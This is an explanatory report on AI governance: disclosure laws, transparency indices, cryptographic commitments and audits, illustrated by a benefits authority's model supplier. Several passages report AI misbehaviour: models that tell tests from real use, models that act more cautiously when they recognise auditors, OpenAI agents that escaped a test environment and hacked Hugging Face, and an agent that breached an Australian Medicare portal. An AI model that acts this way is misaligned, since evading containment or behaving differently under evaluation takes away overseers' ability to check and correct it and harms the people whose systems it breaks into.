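# Transparency, verifiability and decentralisation as governance properties for AI systems

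## What the three properties mean and why they are wanted

Researchers, engineers and regulators propose transparency, verifiability and decentralisation for artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that people who depend on a system do not have to rely on its owner's word. Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about a system, verifiability concerns whether they can check what they learn, and decentralisation concerns how many parties share control. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

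People want these properties because developers know much more about their AI systems than outsiders do. A company that trains an AI system knows which data it used, which tests it ran, which results it left out of its publications and which version is answering customers today. Customers, governments and the people whose cases the system helps to decide see only the finished product and what the company chooses to write about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these outsiders bear the consequences of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The two averages are not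 directly comparable because the index had changed its criteria and added new companies, but some developers had stopped publishing facts that they used to publish.

### A benefits authority and its supplier

Suppose a public authority decides benefit claims using a company's model, which runs on the company's own computers. The authority sends each claimant's file over the internet, the model returns a draft decision, and an official signs it. A claimant who loses may want to know whether the draft came from the model the authority tested or from a cheaper one the company has since swapped in. The authority is little better able to find out, because it sees only the files it sends and the drafts it gets back.

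Nevada was about to start using a system of this kind in March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state's employment agency had bought a Google-run tool that takes the evidence from an appeal hearing, checks it against Nevada law and drafts a ruling for a human referee to sign. To meet the contract, the tool had to produce rulings that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. In trials on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the agency's director said these faults no longer occurred. Claimants cannot choose whether the tool handles their appeal.

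Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* described Nevada's plan to build on Google's cloud service and connect it to a database of unemployment law and past cases. Nevada did not train its own model. An agency spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google would have no access to personally identifiable information from the hearings and could not use the confidential data for other purposes. Claimants have no obvious way to test that assurance. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent. Son thought the platform was secure and worried more that human reviewers would trust its rulings too much.

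### What a model consists of

A model like the one in the benefits example is a very large mathematical function. Engineers write its general form, *f*, but leave billions of numbers in it, the weights *w*, to be set by training. During training, a computer runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where cryptography and AI meet, describes the general form as a class of possible programs, one of which the weights specify.

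Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer AI21 Labs reported a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. Wan and colleagues note that the company no longer gave one a year later.

Inference means running the trained model to compute an output *y* = *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) from an input *x*. For the benefits authority, *x* is the claimant's file plus the accompanying instructions and passages of law, and *y* is the draft decision. A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its provider is the company that runs it for users. Often they are the same company. If the weights stay on the provider's computers, users can only send *x* and receive *y*. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data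 and code. Because a developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately, the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum.

One more concept, from cryptography, comes up whenever people try to check any of this. A commitment is a short published fingerprint that binds its author to a file, such as a set of weights, without revealing it. The usual ingredient is a hash function, *H*, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, a file that differs in a single digit gives an unrelated one, and for the functions in common use there is no publicly known practical way to find two files that match. So the company can publish *c* = *H*(*w*) on the day the authority tests the model. If an inspector later receives the weights that the company says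 it has been using, the inspector hashes them and compares the result with *c*. (Where outsiders might guess the contents of a file, the author hashes it together with a secret random number, so that nobody can find the contents by trying candidates.)

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre. A verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the operator must be able to show later that the work it declared matches that traffic. However, a commitment shows only that two files are the same, not that the file is any good or that it was the one in use when a particular claimant's case came up.

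### The definitions, and how the properties come apart

Transparency means that relevant facts about an AI system and its developer are available to those who need them, in a form they can use. The facts need not be public. A claimant needs the reasons for a decision in plain language, and an inspector may need the weights and raw test results, which would be useless to the claimant. Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure.

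Verifiability means that someone can check whether a claim is true without trusting whoever made it. A claim is not verifiable if the only way to check it is to ask the same company again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) similarly defines a model as verifiable if any party about to let it into its systems can independently establish that it is what its producer claims.

Decentralisation means that no single party, or small group acting together, can decide alone how a system is built, changed, used or stopped. People want it partly because a sole owner is a single point of failure and can shut others out. These powers are separate, and a system may spread some of them while one company keeps the rest.

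A safety report can be transparent without being verifiable, running to hundreds of pages yet giving a sceptic nothing to check. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many evaluations but often too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

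A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, offers verifiability with little transparency. It is a cryptographic proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and it does not reveal the calculation's secret inputs. The company could use one to show a claimant that the weights behind the commitment *c* produced the draft decision from the claimant's file. Checking the proof typically takes much less work than repeating the calculation. The claimant would still learn nothing about the data that shaped those weights or how the model treats other people in the same position, and the proof would be valid even if the model were unfair.

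An open-weight model can be decentralised without being transparent. Once the weights are released, thousands of people can run and alter their own copies and the developer cannot recall them, but possibly nobody outside the company knows what went into the training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 points in the transparency index, well below the overall mean, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Open weights also decentralise only some kinds of control, since one company still decides how to build the next version and whether to release it.

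### Four kinds of claim

Statements about an AI system that may need checking fall into four kinds: which model is running, how it was trained, how it behaves and who controls it. Evidence that settles one kind usually does not settle the others.

Suppose the company tells the benefits authority that the model now answering is the one the authority tested. In the notation above, the claim is that *y* = *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) for the agreed *w*. There is reason to doubt such a claim. Allen and colleagues call it "not uncommon" for an organisation to be suspected of running a different program from the one it claims, and a provider saves money if it passes off a smaller model as a larger one. The authority also needs to check more than the weights. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the claim that a deployed AI agent (a model that can use software tools and take actions) is the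 one its operator documented. It calls for evidence including records that identify the model, the descriptions of its tools and each control around it, such as the step at which a human approves an action. All of these must match the versions in force. In the benefits system, too, new instructions or an outdated copy of the law in the database could reverse a decision without any change to *w*.

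Claims about training concern the data, procedure and compute that produced *w*. The commitment does little to verify them. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the published source code and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* explains why this fails for a trained model. Differences in drivers and other underlying software can change the result of a training run, so an honest repetition may produce different weights, and a hash mismatch does not reveal tampering. A signed record of the training run depends on the security of the signer and of the machines whose work it certifies. An attacker who compromises either can obtain a valid record for a run with poisoned data.

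Most people care mainly about how a system behaves, which is hard to establish because *f<sub>w</sub>* has to answer inputs that nobody has tried. Nevada's nine-in-ten requirement is a claim about behaviour, and its meaning depends on which old appeals the agency picked and which state workers marked the answers. Two systems could both score 90 percent even if one made its mistakes at random and the other made most of them in cases where claimants speak little English. Tests have also become less dependable as models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

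Decentralisation concerns who controls a system, meaning who can replace the weights, rewrite the instructions, read the data or switch the service off. Little of this can be proved mathematically, and the evidence is mostly in contracts, ownership and the list of people who hold the keys. It is easy to mistake control of one part of a system for control of another. Nevada, for example, is to control the encryption keys for its appeals data, which determine who can read the data but give the state no power over when Google updates or retires the underlying model. The label "decentralised" is also a poor guide, and Allen and colleagues warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

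### From stated principles to checkable claims

By the end of the 2010s, many technology companies and research groups had published ethical principles for AI. These principles were not binding, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), written by Miles Brundage and a large group of colleagues after an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, argued that developers should move from principles to verifiable claims. These are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, a looser standard than mathematical proof. The report used aviation as its model, because passengers rely on a system of technology, law and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity.

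The report sorted the means of checking into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms act on people and their incentives, and include outside audits, exercises in which a team looks for ways to misuse the system, rewards for reporting flaws, and shared records of incidents. Software mechanisms, such as logs of how a system was built and used, give evidence about that particular system. For hardware, the report proposed chips with built-in security features, more precise measurement of computing power, and public funding for computing so that academics could test industry's claims.

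Part of the argument was economic. If customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same promises at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026, using its usual name, adverse selection. Checkable claims would let careful developers benefit commercially from their care. They would also let developers see that their rivals are not cutting corners, which would remove one reason to do so themselves.

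The 2020 report acknowledged limits to verifiability. Narrow claims, such as a score on one safety test, are easier to check than broad ones, such as "this system is safe", but the public mostly cares about the broad ones. People may never use the means of checking that they have. Someone who shows that a claim is false may also lack the power to do anything about it. For example, a claimant with proof that the company swapped the model still needs a court or regulator willing to act.

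Two later arguments develop the idea differently. Brundage and colleagues hold that publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want audits, in which an independent party examines confidential material against stated criteria and publishes its conclusions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, emphasised openness in a September 2025 post, *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. Buterin granted that a closed system can be secure, but argued that it cannot give parties who distrust one another common knowledge that it is secure.

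In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the company shows its system to the authority's security staff under a secrecy agreement, and they find it sound. The authority now knows that the system is sound, but the claimant does not, because an outsider cannot tell a thorough inspection from a friendly one. The authority cannot end a dispute by pointing to an inspection the claimant has no reason to trust. If anyone could run the check, the claimant's lawyer, the authority and the judge could each run it, and each would know that the others could too.

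The disagreement is about whether an intermediary is good enough. If all sides trust the same auditor, they get most of the benefits of common knowledge and the company keeps its secrets. But rival states may not find an auditor they all trust, and a claimant may reasonably doubt one paid by the authority or the company. Full openness also carries a risk, since details of a system's safeguards can help people break them. Cryptographic proofs avoid part of the dilemma by letting everyone check one fact while the rest stays secret, but they work best for exact statements about a calculation and less well for claims such as "the model treats claimants fairly".

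## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help both regulators and criminals. Few facts about an AI system are that sensitive, but the example shows why publishing everything and publishing nothing are both poor rules. A disclosure rule needs to specify which facts the developer must release, to whom, when, and in how much detail.

### Four decisions

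The facts worth disclosing about a model include its training data, training compute, test results, incidents, and any internal use before release. Training data shapes what a model learns, and the model sometimes repeats it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites research that recovered training examples, including personal information, from a model's outputs. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and some laws use it to decide which models they cover. Internal use is easy to overlook because a developer may run its strongest model on its own work for months before release, when outsiders have no product to examine.

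Information about an AI system can be disclosed to the public, a regulator, an auditor or the people the system affects. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who build and use systems of several cooperating AI agents. Some wanted step-by-step logs so that developers could find faults. Others thought users mostly need to know what a tool cannot do, which one of them said product launches rarely mention. The sample is too small to show how common either view is, but no single document would have satisfied everyone interviewed.

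People affected by an algorithm can easily end up with no information about it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background, and some of the wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When people challenged the system, officials said that they themselves could not access the algorithm's inputs. A disclosure rule designed only for the public and the regulator would not have given those officials the information they lacked.

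Recipients need information while they can still act on it. A buyer needs test results before signing a contract, and a regulator needs to hear of an accident while there is time to contain it. Disclosures made at release go out of date because providers keep changing their models. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a scorecard of what providers disclose about these changes, based on public documents and ordinary developer access. A low score means that outsiders cannot confirm what changed, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

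The easiest way for a developer to comply with disclosure requirements while revealing little is to leave out detail. Islam and Zaman point out that naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a data source does not reveal which pages the developer selected or how it altered them.

### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means giving each recipient only the information needed for a stated purpose. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe the task as deciding who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with that knowledge (*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*).

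Handing over a file is a poor way to disclose information. The recipient can copy it and pass it on, which Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem. The file may also reveal more than the recipient needs, as when a customer shows a barman a whole driving licence to prove their age. And the sender may have edited the file first. A trusted inspector can avoid all three problems, but the inspector then learns the secrets of everyone they inspect, and somebody has to oversee them.

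Bluemke and colleagues divide the remedy into five parts. Suppose the benefits authority wants to know how often its supplier's model makes mistakes on claims from people who speak little English. The supplier will not hand over the model's weights, and the authority may not share the claimants' files.

- Input privacy lets the test run on the weights and the files without either side reading the other's.
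- Output privacy restricts the result to something like an error rate, from which nobody can work out an individual claimant's details.
- Input verification shows that the weights in the test match the commitment the company published.
- Output verification shows that the computer ran the test the authority wrote, unaltered.
- Flow governance settles who can change these arrangements, for example by requiring both sides to agree.

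Simple versions need little new technology. A company can let researchers send questions to a model on its own computers, and withdraw their access if they abuse it, without releasing the weights. More ambitious versions use cryptography. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, takes heavy calculation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, which splits a calculation among several parties so that none sees the others' inputs, needs less calculation but far more communication between them. When Bluemke and colleagues wrote, the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. They gave the practical example of a joint project by Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems in this way.

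Even with better software, the approach requires somebody to state the purpose in advance, so recipients learn the answers only to questions they thought to ask. If the model's worst errors concern disabled claimants, a test about language will miss them, while a journalist with the full records might find them.

### Duties in law

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of general-purpose models to disclose facts about those models. In December 2026, only the Californian and European requirements were in force. The American columns below are based on the text of the Californian act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the comparison of the three states' laws in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

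| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | First filings due from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds; exempts universities doing academic research | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP |
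| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
| What goes only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Technical documentation, on request; serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

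SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether a model is safe to release, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own internal use. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

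Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act does not require developers to disclose training data or everyday error rates. The benefits authority could learn from such a report that its supplier had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, but not how often the model misreads a payslip.

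The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential material. Large developers send it summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Incident reports go to the same office, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a suitable authority, such as the police, must be warned within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these documents through records requests, but it gets a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

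Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue a developer needs to count as "large", so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. But a developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, although it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

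Californian officials call this design "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* took the phrase from a report by the governor's expert working group. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The act is weaker on checking. It protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general sue over materially false statements, but it gives no official the power to inspect a model or demand raw test results. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

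In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but whether disclosure is enough depends on who reads what the companies submit.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Illinois followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and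 Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated on purpose and that companies may follow the strictest common standard everywhere. The federal government could still override the state laws. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to press states not to regulate AI in ways that conflict with national policy, and a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would write the states' approach into federal law and replace their own laws.

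The European Union's AI Act divides the information differently. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model get separate information about its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training data, on a template that covers the main datasets and, for scraped material, the top tenth of web domains by volume. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its website was a major source, but not which articles the provider used.

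Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless their models pose "systemic risk", but must still provide the public summary. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. SB 53 does not give officials this means of checking.

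### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the main attempt to measure disclosure by whole companies. The researchers write 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. They ask companies to report on each indicator, score the answers and give the companies a chance to clarify them. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, they contacted 23 companies and had to compile six of the edition's 13 reports themselves, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

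The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies for reports that could include previously unpublished facts. The fall may partly reflect the 2025 edition's stricter criteria and new companies.

Comparing the same companies removes one of these problems. Of the nine that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. Only IBM and Writer improved. Companies also became less willing to take part, which stricter criteria cannot explain. Of those contacted, 74 percent agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

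The topics companies disclosed least about included training data, compute, how people use the models, and the models' effect on the economy. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on training resources as the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for this information before they buy.

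Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing criteria by scoring 41 releases or groups of releases with downloadable weights on the same 24 indicators, all about a model's initial training. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to collect evidence and propose scores, then both checked every entry. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last few releases. The sample is selective, and a lower score means that the evidence for the newer model no longer met a criterion, not that anyone withdrew an old document.

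Total scores can also hide the loss of specific disclosures. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and the share of training data each supplied. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2, mainly because Meta described its data processing better, but Meta never restored the breakdown by named source. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family that publishes its data and code, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 had gained three indicators and lost three others, including the compute used in the final training run.

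Other criteria give higher scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation duties. The mean was 64 percent, and Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, reached 90 percent. Buyers should therefore check which questions each score covers before comparing scores.

### The case for secrecy

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for withholding information, and a serious one. Part of a developer's advantage lies in choices about data and method that a rival could copy from a few pages of text, and disclosure can't be undone. A company that discloses alone also puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, but this is a better argument for requiring all developers to disclose than for secrecy. IBM's score of 95, which included six indicators that no other company satisfied,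 shows that a company can disclose widely and still sell AI to businesses. It is weaker evidence about companies competing to build the most capable models, since they may have more to lose.

Secrecy about training data can also protect a developer from lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A developer with doubtful sources has a strong motive to describe them vaguely, and officials have no reason to protect secrecy kept for that purpose as they would a trade secret.

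The risk of theft justifies keeping the layout of a developer's defences secret. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and a detailed account of how the developer protects the weights would help a thief. But this risk does not justify withholding whether the defences passed an independent test, or any information about training data and incidents.

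Detailed results can also help people misuse a model. A full record of a biological-weapons test might show which requests produce useful answers, and the developer cannot withdraw the model's weights if they are already public. A sensible division is to publish a summary and give the full record to qualified officials, although the public then has to trust the officials because it cannot check the summary itself.

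Disclosure that speeds up rivals can harm safety as well as a developer's commercial position. If a developer publishes a method that makes models much more capable, careless competitors and hostile governments get it too, and everyone has less time to prepare safeguards. A rival can use even a compute figure to work out how much it needs to spend. This is a strong reason to protect training methods, but it gives developers little reason to withhold failure rates or accounts of what happened when a model escaped control.

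In most cases, then, the reasons for secrecy justify withholding some details from some recipients, and the harder problem is who decides what to withhold. Under SB 53, the developer decides. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, though the act does not provide for anyone to compare the two versions.

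### How disclosure fails

Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original records, from communication, in which the company describes what it has chosen not to show. Communication is easier to read, but the company controls the account. SB 53 mostly requires communication, since the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics and the model report contains summaries. A developer could meet every formal requirement with accurate sentences that no event could contradict, leaving readers with nothing to act on. A buyer can check whether the document says what result would have stopped the release. If it doesn't, it contains no commitment on that point.

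Reports may also arrive late or not at all. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A government that learns of a breach after three months has lost most of its chance to warn people or preserve evidence.

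New York and Illinois have chosen a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but a deadline applies only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that this fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the act's definition, theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its own developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

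An intrusion like the one in Australia would probably also fall outside the definition, and New York and Illinois use much the same wording. Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto the earlier one. Whether or not he is right, a reporting rule meant to give early warning has to cover near misses, because a report made after 50 people have died comes too late to serve that purpose.

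Too much information can be a problem for readers, as can too little. A team of specialists took a year to produce the 2025 transparency index, which covers 13 companies, while a benefits office choosing between suppliers has perhaps a few weeks. Naik and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of a system's output, especially faulty ones, made people rely on it too much. Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens would find raw records hard to use, but argue that journalists, academics and campaign groups can read them on citizens' behalf. This works for famous models with many critics, but a small supplier's tool for drafting benefit decisions may have no outside readers. The authority should therefore ask for a short statement of known faults and keep the full records available for anyone who wants to check it.

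Governments can be as secretive as companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

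Some test questions are better kept secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. This reasoning does not apply to the criteria for delaying a release, the identity of the officials who decide, or a company's right of appeal. If these are secret, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a political favour. A company can also present government access to its model as approval, when the officials may have found problems or barely looked.

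### Seeing a system and having power over its owner

Even complete and timely disclosure may change nothing. Busuioc and colleagues treat transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. They say accountability also needs a forum, such as a court, parliament or ombudsman, that considers the information, questions the people responsible and can impose consequences if their answers are inadequate.

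Busuioc and colleagues reject the conclusion that transparency is overrated. If disclosure has no effect, they argue, the fault lies with the institutions that should have acted on it, and those institutions could not act at all without disclosure. The Dutch families had courts and a parliament, but could not get the inputs they needed to contest the accusations. The argument also counts against laws that require only publication, because a developer can disclose a risk and leave it unaddressed if nobody has the authority to make it act.

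The benefits authority can get that power through its contract. The contract can require the supplier to give notice before any change to the model or its instructions, to report errors within a fixed number of days, and to let the authority suspend the service and return to human drafting if the supplier fails to do either. The right to suspend matters most, and it works only if the authority has kept enough trained staff to do the drafting.

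## Having outsiders examine the system and the company

The benefits authority can suspend its supplier for breaching their contract only if it can detect the breach. One way to do so is an audit, in which an independent party examines material that the supplier will not publish. How far outsiders can rely on the audit's conclusions depends on how much the auditor saw and who could stop it from reporting.

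### From a claim to a checked claim

Suppose the supplier claims its model drafts the correct decision in at least nine out of ten cases. Auditing that claim takes seven steps.

1. The auditor and the authority agree on the scope. It should include the model's instructions and its database of law as well as the weights, because a fault in any of them can reverse a decision.
2. They fix the criteria before anyone runs a test. "Correct" might mean that the draft matches the outcome two experienced officials reached separately from the same file.
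3. The supplier gives the auditor access to the system, its records and the staff who maintain it. The auditor hashes the weights and compares the result with the published commitment.
4. The auditor tests the system on old claims that it has drawn at random, since a supplier could pick easy ones.
5. The auditor writes a report on its methods, its findings and what it could not examine. The supplier may correct errors of fact but not change the conclusions.
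6. The authority publishes the conclusions and keeps claimants' details and trade secrets confidential.
7. The supplier corrects any faults by an agreed date, and the auditor tests again. A later change to the model or its instructions makes a new test necessary.

The sample size limits what the fourth step can show. If the model gets a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn claims right, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 900 correct drafts out of 1,000, that is about two percentage points either way. But if only 50 of those claims came from people who speak little English, and the model got 45 of them right, the margin for that group is about eight points. The auditor would have to draw extra claims from that group to say anything useful about it.

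Auditors need far more tests to check for rare failures. If a system passes all of *n* random tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and those tests must resemble real use.

A badly chosen scope can make an audit useless even if everything in the report is true. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Avani Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and so has a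 commercial interest in stricter audit rules.

Criteria are harder to write for the most capable models than for a benefits tool. Ajeya Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more investigating open questions and publishing the evidence. This is a good reason not to expect a pass or fail verdict on whether a frontier model is safe. It applies much less to the benefits authority, which can take its criteria from the law on benefits.

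### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor may be able to send a model questions, study its weights, or examine the company's records and talk to its staff.

| Access | Claims it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the running service | Whether a particular fault exists; the error rate on a sample of cases | Whether the system has other serious faults; which weights produced the answers; how the developer trained them |
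| Weights and internal calculations | Whether the weights match a commitment; how the model behaves in tests the company cannot watch | Whether customers get the same weights; whether staff follow the company's safety rules |
| Documents, staff and logs | Which tests the company ran and which results it left out; who can change the model; what happened in an incident | How the model will behave in new situations; whether the company held documents back |

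Unlike the other two kinds of access, queries require no special permission. An auditor who uses an ordinary customer account sees what ordinary customers see. But queries alone cannot support most of the claims people care about. The provider chooses which model answers and can give a known auditor a better one. The auditor also has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and will probably miss a fault that appears only with an unusual combination of facts.

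The model may also behave differently for an auditor even if the provider does nothing. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who was supposedly asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously and to reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to notice. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

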